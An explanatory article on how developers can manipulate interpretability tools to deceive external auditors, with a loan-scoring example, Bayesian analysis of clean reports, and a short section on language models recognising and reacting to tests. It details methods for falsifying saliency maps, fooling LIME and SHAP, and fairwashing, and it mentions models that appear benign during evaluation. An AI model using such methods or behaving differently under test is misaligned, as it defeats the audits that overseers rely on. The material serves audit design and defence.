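# Trusting interpretability tools when the model's developer could manipulate them

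## What an interpretability audit is and what it relies on

An interpretability audit is a check on an AI model in which the auditor examines the model's internal computation as well as its answers. The auditor uses interpretability tools, which are methods that describe what a model computes internally or which parts of an input drive its output. Researchers use many of these tools to study and debug models they built themselves. In an audit, an outsider instead uses them to check a company's claims about its own model, which the company supplies.

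### The parties and a running example

An audit involves three parties. The developer trains the model and hands it over or gives access to it. The external auditor checks claims about a model it did not train. Other people rely on the auditor's report and cannot repeat the work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the most advanced AI companies, counts users, insurers, investors and policymakers among them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) reserves "external" for auditors hired by the audited organisation and uses "third-party" for those it does not hire, such as regulators and journalists. The difference matters little for interpretability, because neither kind trained the model and both need the developer's cooperation to see more than the public sees.

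Suppose a company trains a neural network to score loan applications and sells it to banks. The application form does not ask for race, but it asks for postcode, employer, schooling and three years of bank transactions, which in many cities are enough to guess an applicant's race fairly well. A regulator notices that the banks refuse Black applicants more often than white applicants with similar incomes, and suspects that the model has learned to infer race and lower Black applicants' scores because of it. The developer claims that race plays no part in the score. An external auditor has to check that claim, and the banks, the regulator and the applicants will act on the auditor's report.

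Some laws already require similar audits. New York City's Local Law 144, which Cen and Alur use as a case study, requires an independent auditor to test automated hiring tools for disparate impact (worse outcomes for one group than for another) before first use and every year after that. Such a test can show that a gap exists but not what inside the tool produces it, which is what an interpretability audit is meant to find.

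### What the tools read and report

A neural network computes with layers of simple units. A unit's output for a given input is its activation, and learned numbers called weights set how strongly units influence one another. Some interpretability tools explain one of the network's decisions, while others describe one of its parts. Most give post-hoc explanations, meaning that they explain a finished model that wasn't designed to be readable.

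A saliency map is a picture, or for the loan model a list of numbers, showing which parts of one input mattered to one output. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computes its maps from the gradient of the network's score. Near a particular image x₀, the score S(x) is approximately linear, S(x) ≈ w·x + b, where w is the gradient of S at x₀. A large entry in w marks a pixel where a tiny change would move the score a lot, and the map displays the sizes of these entries. In the loan model, a large entry at "postcode" would mean that this applicant's score is sensitive to the postcode.

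*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presents LIME, a method that needs no derivatives. LIME makes many altered copies of an input by removing words or greying out patches, then queries the model on each copy. It fits a simple model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. This simple model, g, is chosen to minimise L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L measures how poorly g approximates the real model f, π sets which copies count as close, and Ω penalises complexity. The coefficients of g are the explanation, and they need to hold only near that input.

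SHAP splits one prediction among the features of the input. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the rule from game theory. A feature's share is the change in the expected output when that feature becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known. For example, a loan model might have two features and an average score of 0.50. Learning only an applicant's income moves the expected score to 0.60, learning only the postcode moves it to 0.40, and learning both gives 0.45. Income adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.05 if it comes second, so its share is +0.075. Postcode subtracts 0.10 if it comes first and 0.15 if it comes second, so its share is −0.125. The shares sum to −0.05, the difference between this applicant's score and the average. One version of the method, Kernel SHAP, estimates the shares much as LIME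 would, by querying altered inputs and fitting a weighted linear model. Other versions use the structure of a particular type of model and don't need the fitting.

Feature visualization describes a unit by generating an image that strongly activates it. *Feature Visualization* (2017) presents a method that starts from random noise and gradually adjusts the image to increase the unit's response. Without constraints, the result is usually a noisy pattern that activates the network but means nothing to a person, so researchers add constraints that favour natural-looking images. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues note that others have proposed the method as an audit tool. It suits networks that take images. On the loan model, it would produce an artificial application form, quite possibly one that no applicant would ever submit.

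Another way to answer the same question is to run a large dataset through the network and collect the inputs to which the unit responds most, called its top-activating examples. Each method can help correct the other. In *Feature Visualization*, one synthetic image suggested a unit that detects the tops of dogs' heads. A more varied set of synthetic images pointed to fur texture instead, and the dataset examples supported this, since the unit also responded to a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. However, real examples mix the features that cause a unit to respond with others that tend to accompany them. If a unit in the loan model responds most to applicants from three postcodes, it may track the postcode, race, or the closure of a local factory.

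In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) define a feature as a direction in a layer's activations, or a weighted combination of its neurons, and a circuit as a set of features and the weights that connect them. In an image network, they found a circuit that detects cars by combining features for wheels and windows. In the loan model, it would be damning to find a circuit in which postcode and spending history feed a feature that tracks race, and that feature lowers the score. Single neurons are often poor units for describing circuits because one neuron can respond to unrelated things. One neuron in the same image network responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

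A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) give the example of a probe that predicts whether a chatbot's user came across as conservative or liberal. If the probe failed, that would be better evidence than sample chats that the chatbot does not pander to users' politics. The same test works for race in the loan model, though a weak probe may miss information that a better one would find. A successful probe shows only that the information is present, since the network may not use it to compute its score.

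Sparse features are meant to avoid the problem of neurons with several meanings. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), first released by the AI company Anthropic in 2024, applied the technique to Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet and found readable features, some of them related to bias and deception. The autoencoder may not always be necessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary neurons in the MLP layers of language models give as sparse a description as an autoencoder's features do.

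### Why an auditor would look inside at all

Behavioural tests feed a model chosen inputs and examine the outputs, so they cover only the inputs that someone tried. An application form with twenty fields and ten possible answers to each allows 10²⁰ different applications. An auditor who ran a billion of them would have tried one in every hundred billion. A decent sample is enough to estimate average approval rates, but it can easily miss rare behaviour, such as a penalty that falls only on applicants from one district who hold one type of account. Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a model without further assumptions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, similarly warn that risks are not necessarily low just because red-teaming, the deliberate search for failures, found none. They add that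 general-purpose models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which is more of a problem for audits of chatbots than of loan scorers.

Auditors also want to know why a model decides as it does. Casper and colleagues observe that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still be biased in its reasoning. The loan model could approve Black and white applicants at equal rates in a test sample and still subtract points for race, if the Black applicants in that sample happened to have higher incomes. Even when a behavioural test catches a failure, it reveals little about the cause. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, gives the example of a prompt that gets past a chatbot's safeguard. The test shows that the safeguard can be bypassed, but not which components failed.

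There is evidence that explanations can reveal flaws that test scores miss. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. The explanation method LIME showed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which are unrelated to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Testing on more posts from the same collection would have kept producing high scores, because the same pattern was present throughout the collection. This was an easy test for LIME, though, because nobody had tried to hide the pattern.

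### Three kinds of access

What an auditor can do with these tools depends on what the developer lets them see. Casper and colleagues distinguish several kinds of access, three of which matter most here.

With black-box access, the auditor can only query the model and see its outputs. In the loan case, the auditor could submit pairs of applications that match in every field except the postcode and compare the scores. LIME and Kernel SHAP also need only this level of access. Cen and Alur regard black-box access as the minimum for any audit. They think its particular strength is that the auditor can attribute the evidence to the system with certainty. If two matched applications get different scores, the model produced that difference, and the finding doesn't depend on a correct theory of the model's internals. They accept that such an audit can't reveal everything, including the developer's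 intentions.

White-box access gives the auditor the model's weights, activations and gradients, and lets the auditor fine-tune the model, meaning train it further. The auditor could then test every layer of the loan model with a probe for race. Gradient-based saliency maps, feature visualization, circuits and sparse features also require access to internals. Grey-box access covers the many levels between black-box and white-box access, in which the developer exposes some internal information, such as selected activations, and withholds the rest. Casper and colleagues argue that white-box access allows far more scrutiny than queries alone.

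Outside-the-box access is access to the model's training data, code, documentation, deployment details and the results of the developer's own tests. With it, the auditor could read the records the loan model learned from. If those records contain years of decisions by loan officers who turned Black applicants away, they are a likely source of the bias. The developer's test results might show whether anyone at the company had noticed it. The auditor could not simply read this information off the weights.

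### The assumption behind the tools

*White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) points out that access to a model is not the same as usable evidence, and that a tool's readable output still needs validation. Suppose SHAP gives postcode a share close to zero for every applicant the auditor tests, and the probe for race finds nothing. The auditor can conclude that the model does not use race only if these results come from how the model treats real applicants.

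So the audit assumes that a tool's report depends on what the model does, not on what its maker wants shown. Researchers who study their own models can usually take this for granted, since they may misread a tool but have no motive to fool themselves. But the company that sells the loan model stands to lose its customers if the auditor finds a feature for race, and it had full control of the weights before the auditor saw them.

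## Why a clean report means less when the model could have been altered

A clean report is one that finds no sign of the problem the auditor was looking for. It is weaker evidence that the problem is absent if the developer can alter the model's weights to change the tool's report without changing the model's behavior. How much weaker depends on how many developers with something to hide would do this.

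### What makes a tool manipulable

Geirhos and colleagues give two definitions of unreliability that don't match. In words, a visualization method is unreliable if someone can change a unit's visualization without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test data. Under their formula, a method m is unreliable if there are two units u and v that behave differently but have the same visualization, written m(u) = m(v).

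A tool can have either failure without the other. One tool might print a correct description of a model, followed by a serial number that depends on irrelevant details of the weights. A developer can change the number without changing the model's behaviour, so the tool is unreliable in the verbal sense, yet an auditor could safely use the description. Another tool might print "no problem found" for every model. Nobody can change its report, but an auditor cannot use it to distinguish one model from another.

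Call the loan model guilty if it infers race and lowers Black applicants' scores, and innocent otherwise. An auditor has to infer the model's behaviour from the report. If a guilty model and an innocent one produce the same SHAP values, the auditor can't tell them apart from those values, however carefully they read them, and the guilty model can pass. A change to the report does less harm if it still leaves the auditor something to follow up, as it would if fine-tuning moved the largest SHAP share in a guilty model from postcode to employer.

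Manipulation is dangerous when the developer can choose what the report changes to and picks the report of a harmless model. Geirhos and colleagues did the equivalent in an image network. They altered a unit that responds to feathers in photographs so that it has the visualization of a donut unit but still behaves as it did before.

For an audit, then, a tool is manipulable if a developer can turn a guilty model f into a model f′ that meets two conditions:

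- f′(x) ≈ f(x) on ordinary inputs x, so that f′ is still guilty;
- the tool's report on f would have incriminated it, but its report on f′ is one the auditor would accept from an innocent model.

An altered model can be approximately equal (≈) to the original by different standards. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, a survey of attacks on model explanations, describe model manipulation as leaving predictive performance intact, but their formula sets the much stricter requirement that outputs be similar on every input in the dataset. Two loan models that each judge 90% of applicants correctly could disagree about 20% of them if they make their mistakes on different people. An experiment that preserves only accuracy therefore doesn't establish whether the altered model still treats each applicant as the original did.

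The first condition constrains f′ only on ordinary inputs. Many tools feed the model off-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike those it receives in use, such as LIME's altered copies or the synthetic images of feature visualization. A developer can change how f′ responds to those inputs, and the banks that use the model will see no difference.

### Five points where the evidence can go wrong

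Altering the model is only one way to produce a misleading report. The others call for different precautions.

A developer can manipulate an explanation through the input. Baniecki and Biecek describe attacks in which changing a photograph too slightly for a person to see leaves the prediction "dog" the same but completely changes the explanation. Such changes are harder to hide in a loan application, where anyone can read the income field, but a developer who supplies the test applications can choose which ones to include. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) cites work by Fukuchi and colleagues on a model producer that explains its model by showing a stealthily biased sample of the training data. SHAP can also mislead because it compares an applicant with an average over a reference dataset. If everyone in that dataset shared the applicant's postcode, SHAP would assign the postcode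 zero contribution, however heavily the model relied on it. Auditors can prevent this by choosing both the test inputs and the reference data themselves.

In model manipulation, the developer changes the model's weights and leaves the auditor's inputs unchanged, so choosing the test inputs is not enough to protect the auditor. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) contrasts this with earlier attacks, which changed the inputs. A developer can also combine an altered model with a special input called a trigger. In *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), adding a trigger patch to an image changed the model's prediction, but the explanation stayed the same as for the image without the patch. A loan model altered in this way could refuse anyone with an account at a particular bank and still give the explanation it would give for an approval.

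Whoever supplies the explanations can choose among them, even when nobody has tampered with the model or its inputs. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, describe providers who switch methods, adjust settings or rerun a partly random method until it gives a convenient answer. Every answer is technically correct. In their example, several algorithms look for changes that would reverse the decision on one rejected applicant from an Australian credit dataset. One algorithm changes only the bank-account entry, another changes only the figure for other investments, and a third changes all fourteen entries, including the applicant's sex. A bank that bought the loan model could pick whichever explanation suited it without any access to the weights.

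The usual purpose of manipulating explanations is fairwashing, which means using them to make an unfair model look fair. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes a version in which a company builds a second model that closely matches the unfair model's predictions but has fair-looking explanations. An auditor can avoid most of these problems by running the tools directly on the original model, with settings fixed in advance.

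A developer could submit a fair model for audit and sell banks a different one. Even if the interpretability tools worked perfectly, the report would describe a model the banks don't use. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits, and from the second level up they expect auditors to check that the audited model is the one in use.

An interpretability tool can be wrong even when nobody has manipulated the model. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of training photographs in which every cow stands on grass. A unit that detects only grass might produce a realistic picture of a cow on grass, and the auditor would mistake it for a cow detector. There may also be no single right answer. Goethals and colleagues note that there is no mathematically unique way to divide a decision among features, so each method relies on its own assumptions. Checking the developer's honesty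 would not catch any of these errors.

### When the model itself reacts to the test

A language model may behave differently when it recognises a test, even if its developer is honest. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of deception and of recognising tests may try to appear benign during evaluation and act differently in use.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether twelve models could distinguish records of tests from records of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The study did not measure whether models act on this ability.

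The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' statements that they are being tested have little effect on their behaviour. But models can also recognise a test without saying so. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's review of its own model Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal state linked awareness of a test to one of its concrete choices. As cheema complains, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how far or in which direction this changed the model's behaviour, so an outsider can't use the 43% to correct the audit's results.

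A developer who manipulates a model distorts the interpretability tool's report without changing the model's behaviour on ordinary inputs. A model that changes its behaviour when tested is a different problem, because a tool that reads its internals may still be accurate. Interpretability can therefore be part of the remedy. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes on internal activations could distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models studied. But an auditor who relies on such a probe still needs to know that the developer has not interfered with the activations. The two problems can also occur together, if a developer deliberately trains a model to recognise audits.

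### What a clean report is worth

Some invented numbers illustrate how possible manipulation weakens the evidence from a clean report. Suppose auditors examine 1,000 loan models, and 200 have the fault they are looking for. Before seeing a report, the auditors can be 80% confident that a given model is fault-free. A fault-free model gets a clean report 95% of the time. A faulty model that nobody has manipulated gets one 20% of the time, because the tools sometimes miss the fault. If the developer has manipulated the faulty model, that rises to 95%, the same rate as for a fault-free model.

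Of the 800 innocent models, 760 get clean reports. If no guilty developer manipulates, 40 guilty models get them too, so a clean report raises confidence in innocence to 760/800, or 95%. If half of the guilty developers manipulate, their 100 models get 95 clean reports and the other 100 guilty models get 20, so confidence rises only to 760/875, about 87%. If they all manipulate, 190 guilty models pass, and confidence stays at the auditors' initial 80% (760/950). *Belief formation and the persistence of biased beliefs* (2023) gives the general rule that one-sided evidence is uninformative if it would arrive whatever the truth was, so someone who reasons by Bayes' rule should keep their prior belief.

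For any share s of guilty developers who manipulate, a guilty model gets a clean report with probability 0.20 + 0.75s. Confidence in innocence after a clean report is therefore

0.76 / (0.76 + 0.2 × (0.20 + 0.75s)).

If the regulator wants 90% confidence before it drops the case, a clean report is enough only when s, the share of guilty developers who would manipulate their models, is below about 0.30. The regulator doesn't need an exact figure for s, but it needs some reason to believe s is below that threshold.

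Possible manipulation weakens incriminating reports less than clean ones. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a report is under one hypothesis than under the other, and multiplying the prior odds by it gives the new odds. An innocent model gets an incriminating report 5% of the time and an unmanipulated guilty one 80% of the time, so the ratio in favour of guilt is 16. If half of the guilty developers manipulate their models, the 80% drops to 42.5% and the ratio to 8.5. If all of them do, the ratio drops to 1.

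| Guilty developers who manipulate | Likelihood ratio of a clean report, for innocence | Confidence in innocence after it | Likelihood ratio of an incriminating report, for guilt | Confidence in guilt after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75 | 95% | 16 | 80% |
| Half | 1.65 | 87% | 8.5 | 68% |
| Nine in ten | 1.09 | 81% | 2.5 | 38% |
| All | 1 | 80% | 1 | 20% |

Clean reports lose more weight than incriminating ones because guilty developers manipulate reports only to make them look clean. When half of these developers manipulate, the number of guilty models with clean reports nearly triples, from 40 to 115. The number with incriminating reports falls by a little under half, from 160 to 85, and the 40 false alarms among innocent models stay the same. Logarithms give a fair measure of the lost weight, since the likelihood ratios of independent pieces of evidence multiply and their logarithms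 therefore add. On that scale, a clean report keeps about a third of its weight and an incriminating one about three quarters.

A report that finds a problem is also easier to check than a clean one, because it gives the auditor a specific lead. If a tool points to three postcodes, for example, the auditor can test them with matched applications. Still, 68% confidence is a reason to investigate further and far from enough for a verdict.

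Some audits assume that the top row of the table applies. Brundage and colleagues describe four audit levels. At the second, auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them, and the authors list long-running concealment among the things such an audit cannot detect. A clean report from this kind of audit is weaker evidence for readers who don't share that assumption.

### What the calculation leaves out

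Suppose the auditor in the example uses three tools instead of one, each with the same error rates, and their errors are independent when no one manipulates the model. Without manipulation, three clean reports raise confidence in innocence to 99.8%. If half of the guilty developers manipulate their models to defeat all three tools, confidence reaches only 89%, barely more than after one report, and further tools of the same kind would add almost nothing. But if those developers can defeat only one of the three, confidence after three clean reports is above 99%. Extra tools therefore help mainly when a developer cannot defeat them all at once.

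Baniecki and Biecek cite an experiment in which someone altered an image to distort one explanation method, and an average over several methods was less affected. This result is encouraging, but the attack targeted a single method and changed only the input, so it provides little evidence about whether averaging would work against a developer who knows the full set of tools and can retrain the model against all of them.

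Long runs of agreement can even be suspicious. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) analysed police line-ups in which each witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They also assumed a 1% chance that the line-up is biased, in which case witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt. If guilt and innocence start out equally likely, confidence in guilt peaks after three unanimous witnesses and then falls, without ever reaching 95%, because unanimity is so much more likely in a biased line-up that it becomes evidence of bias.

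In the loan example, confidence levels off instead of falling, because manipulated models pass only as often as innocent ones. Suppose instead that manipulated models always passed, innocent ones still failed one test in twenty, and half of the guilty developers manipulated their models. After fourteen clean reports, confidence that the model is innocent would fall below the original 80%.

The calculation also assumes that manipulation has no drawbacks for the developer and that a manipulated model is about as likely to pass as an innocent one. In practice, whether manipulation succeeds depends on whether the developer or the auditor moves last. Geirhos and colleagues observe that a developer can easily build a model to fool a fixed tool, but an auditor can probably get around a fixed manipulation by updating the tool. If auditors chose their tools after receiving the weights, and manipulated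 models then passed only half the time, a clean report would raise confidence to 88% even if every guilty developer manipulated. A failed attempt might also leave traces in the model. Those traces would be evidence of guilt but not proof, since the developer of an innocent model might tamper with it to avoid a false alarm.

Some deception needs no special technique. A developer whose model should fail an audit could train it again from different random starting points, privately run the auditor's tool on each version, and submit the first one that passes. If each version had an independent 20% chance of a clean report, ten versions would yield at least one 89% of the time. The developer could then sell that version to the banks, so checking that they use the audited model would reveal nothing wrong. In practice the chances may not be independent, because a tool that catches one version may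 catch them all for the same reason. Even so, auditors have good reason to keep their exact tools and settings private until the developer has handed over the weights.

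## Manipulated saliency maps and other after-the-fact explanations

Keeping the choice of tools secret protects an auditor only if other tools still work on a model that the developer altered to mislead one of them. In published experiments on post-hoc explanations, some manipulations that mislead one tool also mislead others, but some don't. Researchers have tested few of the proposed defences against a developer who knew about them.

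### Retraining a network to change its heatmaps

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, imagine a developer who must submit an income-prediction model to a regulator. The regulator checks its accuracy on held-back data and uses a saliency map to see whether race affects the predictions. The developer finds that race does affect them and, instead of removing the bias, retrains the model until the map no longer shows it. Heo and colleagues did this with a network trained on US census data. The original network's map gave high importance to race and sex. After retraining, the map no longer showed either as important, and accuracy was essentially the same.

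The retraining minimises L_C + λL_F, where L_C is the usual loss for classification errors, L_F measures how far the maps are from what the developer wants them to show, and λ sets the weight given to L_F.

In their main experiments, Heo and colleagues retrained three well-known image networks that had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The retraining aimed to make the networks' saliency maps highlight the border of every picture, play down the pixels that had mattered most, or shift their centre. On the full validation set, the networks' top answers were correct about two percentage points less often after retraining, with drops ranging from 0.3 to 3.1 points. The researchers checked the maps on 10,000 images from the same set. In 17 of 18 combinations of network, goal and targeted map method, the maps changed as intended for more than half of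 the images.

The maps came from two methods. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the network's score backwards through the layers and divides it among the inputs. Grad-CAM combines gradients and activations from a late layer into a coarser map. Retraining the network ResNet50 to make LRP highlight borders succeeded on 83% of LRP maps, 81% of plain gradient maps and 42% of Grad-CAM maps. Retraining against Grad-CAM succeeded on 97% of Grad-CAM maps but fewer than 1% of the others. An auditor with a secret second tool would therefore have caught the Grad-CAM manipulation much more easily than the LRP one.

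Producing a specific false explanation was harder. Heo and colleagues tried to swap the explanations for "African elephant" and "firetruck" in pictures that contained both. When they targeted LRP, the swap worked on about 95% of test pictures in one network, about a third in another, and none in the last.

Heo and colleagues tested whether retraining had changed what one of the networks relied on, which would have made its new map accurate. They disturbed pixels in order of their supposed importance and watched the predictions. The retrained network still depended on the pixels that the original map had highlighted, and the new map was a worse guide to which pixels mattered than a random ordering.

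In the regulator scenario, Heo and colleagues conclude that nobody could detect the bias without the original model or the training data, which owners seldom disclose. That is true only if the regulator relies on the saliency map. The census model takes race as an input, so the regulator could test for bias by changing the race on a form and checking whether the prediction changes.

Adding small random noise to the weights did not expose the manipulation. SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over many noisy copies of an input, worked better. Heo and colleagues could make it produce a convincing false map only by losing about 10% of top-5 accuracy (how often the right answer is among the network's five best guesses), and a regulator would probably notice such a loss. But they had trained the network to falsify the plain gradient map, so this result does not show how well SmoothGrad would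 work against a developer who targeted it directly.

### Why real data leave explanations free to change

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* gives a geometric reason why such manipulation is possible. Real inputs fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs, like a sheet of paper in a room. If you know the temperature everywhere on the sheet, you know how it changes along the sheet but not how it changes as you move away from it. Likewise, training and testing examine a model only on real inputs, but a gradient describes how the model's output changes in every direction, including away from those inputs.

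If an input consists of D numbers but real inputs vary in only d independent ways, the data determine the gradient in d directions and leave it free in the other D − d. The study proves that for any classifier and any target explanation, a second classifier exists that gives the same outputs on all real data and whose explanation nearly matches the target. With suitable scaling, the mean squared difference from the target is at most d/D. For images, d is typically far smaller than D, so a developer can make the explanation show almost anything.

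A small loan model from the study makes this concrete. It adds up 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income, where gender is +1 for men and −1 for women, and the logistic function turns the total into a probability of approval. The gradient of the total is (0.9, 0.1), which makes the role of gender obvious. Suppose the form also asks for taxes paid, and everyone pays exactly 40% of their income. Then 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every real applicant, and the bank can add any multiple of it without changing a decision. If it adds 1,000 times that quantity, the total becomes

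0.9 × gender + 400.1 × income − 1,000 × taxes.

For real applicants, the two huge terms almost cancel and leave 0.1 × income, as before. But the explanation now ranks two financial features far above gender.

Despite the trick, an auditor can detect the effect of sex by testing decisions. Changing "female" to "male" on a form adds 1.8 to the total in both versions, which multiplies the odds of approval by about six.

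The study also retrained image networks so that the heatmap for every picture resembled the number 42. Accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent. The outputs also stayed close to those of the original networks, which is a stricter test than similar accuracy. A single altered network misled three gradient-based methods.

Many tools examine how a model responds to changes or inputs that do not occur in ordinary use, so ordinary use does not constrain those responses. A gradient describes what happens when one input changes and the rest stay fixed, but a real applicant's taxes change when their income does. LIME, SHAP and feature visualization also rely on artificial inputs.

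One defence is to discard the part of the gradient that the data don't constrain. The study uses real data to estimate the direction of the "sheet" around each input, then keeps only the part of the explanation that lies along it. If two models agree on all real data, their gradient explanations are identical after this projection. In the loan example, the original and altered models do get matching explanations.

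Unusually, the study tested its defence against a developer who knew about it. Retraining a network specifically to alter the projected maps changed them much less than the earlier manipulation had changed ordinary maps. However, estimating the sheet takes a lot of computing. It took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for one collection of small photographs, and the study did not attempt ImageNet. The auditor also needs representative data from a source other than the developer, because whoever chooses the data influences the estimate.

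### One rule for real people and another for artificial records

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) exploited the artificial records directly in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. Their altered model contains a detector that classifies each input as a real record or one generated by LIME or SHAP. The model decides purely by race or gender when the input looks real, and by an innocuous decoy feature when it looks artificial.

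They tested this on three datasets. COMPAS covers 6,172 criminal defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51.4% of them African-American. Communities and Crime covers 1,994 US communities, and German Credit covers 1,000 loan applicants. The table shows how often the manipulation moved the sensitive feature out of first place in the explanation when the model used one decoy. The last column shows how often the version built to mislead SHAP made the same decision as the openly biased model.

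| Dataset | Sensitive feature | Moved out of first place, LIME | Moved out of first place, SHAP | Same decisions as the biased model (SHAP version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | Share of white residents | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | Gender | 91% | 85% | 80% |

LIME failed almost completely. Its explanations ranked the sensitive feature second or third only about as often as unrelated features, even though the altered models made exactly the same decisions as the biased ones. SHAP did better, still ranking race first for 16% of the COMPAS defendants tested, and for 33% when the model used two decoys. Slack and colleagues attribute this to SHAP's rule that the shares must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average, which tends to spread importance over several features. Their results don't support the claim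 in their introduction that neither tool flagged the sensitive feature for any test case.

These exceptions would matter in an audit, because auditors look at many explanations. If race ranks first in 16% of explanations, an auditor who runs SHAP on twenty randomly chosen defendants has about a 97% chance of seeing it ranked first at least once. Manipulating SHAP also changed many decisions. In Communities and Crime, the altered model disagreed with the biased one on a quarter of cases, so it did not fully preserve the behaviour it was meant to hide.

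Keeping the tools' settings secret would have given the auditor little protection. The manipulations worked just as well when Slack and colleagues changed how LIME weighted its artificial records or how many reference points SHAP used. Keeping the choice of tool secret would have helped more, since models built to mislead LIME did not mislead SHAP, and those built to mislead SHAP had varying success against LIME.

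The scheme depends on the detector. When Slack and colleagues replaced it with versions that could not distinguish real from artificial records, both tools ranked race first again. An auditor could try to defeat the detector by making the artificial records more realistic. However, the experiment changed only the detector, so it does not show whether this defence would work against a developer who trained a new detector on the more realistic records. Realism also makes explanations harder to interpret. If people in a certain postcode mostly work for one employer, a realistic record with a new postcode will usually have a new employer too, and the auditor can't tell which of the two changed the score.

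Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, combined the two tools by multiplying each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. They had noticed that LIME resists the manipulation until the detector becomes quite accurate and then fails abruptly, while SHAP starts to fail earlier but gradually. In their tests on COMPAS, the combined method identified the bias reliably until the detector scored about 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, and then got worse gradually.

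But they tested it only on models built to mislead LIME or SHAP separately, and they acknowledge that a fair comparison needs a manipulation designed for the combination. Multiplication also fails when a manipulation reduces either score to zero. In one example from Slack and colleagues, the manipulation changed LIME's coefficient for race from −0.42 to 0, so the product would be zero whatever the SHAP score. An auditor would do better to keep the two results separate and investigate when they disagree.

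### Explaining a substitute model

A developer who supplies the explanations doesn't need to alter the model. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) considers a company that fears an audit and presents a simple substitute model, a short list of if-then rules, as an explanation of its real one. An algorithm generates many such lists and scores each on how often it disagrees with the real model, how unfair it is and its length. The company then picks the most convenient one.

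Unfairness here means the gap between two groups in the rate of positive predictions. On census data, the real model had a gap of 0.13 between men and women. The chosen substitute had a gap of 0.058 and agreed with the real model on 90.8% of people. An auditing tool ranked gender as the second most important feature in the real model and as the least important in the substitute. The company would have had more trouble with data about reoffending, where the gap between racial groups fell from 0.17 to 0.080 but the substitute agreed with the real model on only 74.8% of people.

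A substitute can agree with a model on nearly every decision and still show a much smaller gap between approval rates for men and women. Suppose a model approves 30% of men and 17% of women, and a substitute makes the same decisions except that it approves another 7 of every 100 women. The gap falls from 13 points to 6. If there are equal numbers of men and women, the substitute still agrees with the model on 96.5% of people.

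Aïvodji and colleagues noticed that a substitute tended to agree with the real model slightly less often on people whose cases had not been used to build it, which suggested a way to detect one. A follow-up, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that this drop is usually too small to rely on. Across four datasets, its substitutes at least halved the measured unfairness while agreeing with the real model on more than 81% to 96% of cases, depending on the dataset, and they did about as well on new people. The substitutes also worked for other models. One agreed with its intended model on 95% of cases and with three others on 93% to 95%, so a company could keep using it after a model update.

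The follow-up proposes that an auditor measure the risk in advance by finding the range of unfairness among all simple models that agree with the real one to a given degree. If some of those models are very fair, the agreement rate is weak evidence that the explanation is honest. The range was wider for the census data than for COMPAS.

In the arithmetic example, every disagreement is in a woman's favour. *Washing the Unwashable* (Shamsabadi et al., 2022) bases a detector on this kind of pattern, comparing how well a substitute matches the real model in different groups. The match varied more between groups for deliberately fairwashed substitutes than for honest ones. The detector also still worked when a developer knew about it and tried to evade it, so it is better tested than most defences. Its practical value is less clear, because an auditor who has the real model's decisions for each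 group can usually measure the gap in approval rates directly.

### Explanations from a remote service

A customer who receives one decision and one explanation over the internet has even less evidence to check the explanation against. In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) compare a service that hides its real reasons to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour and blames something else. The service bases its decision on a forbidden trait, then finds a lawful rule that would have given this customer the same answer and presents that rule as its reason.

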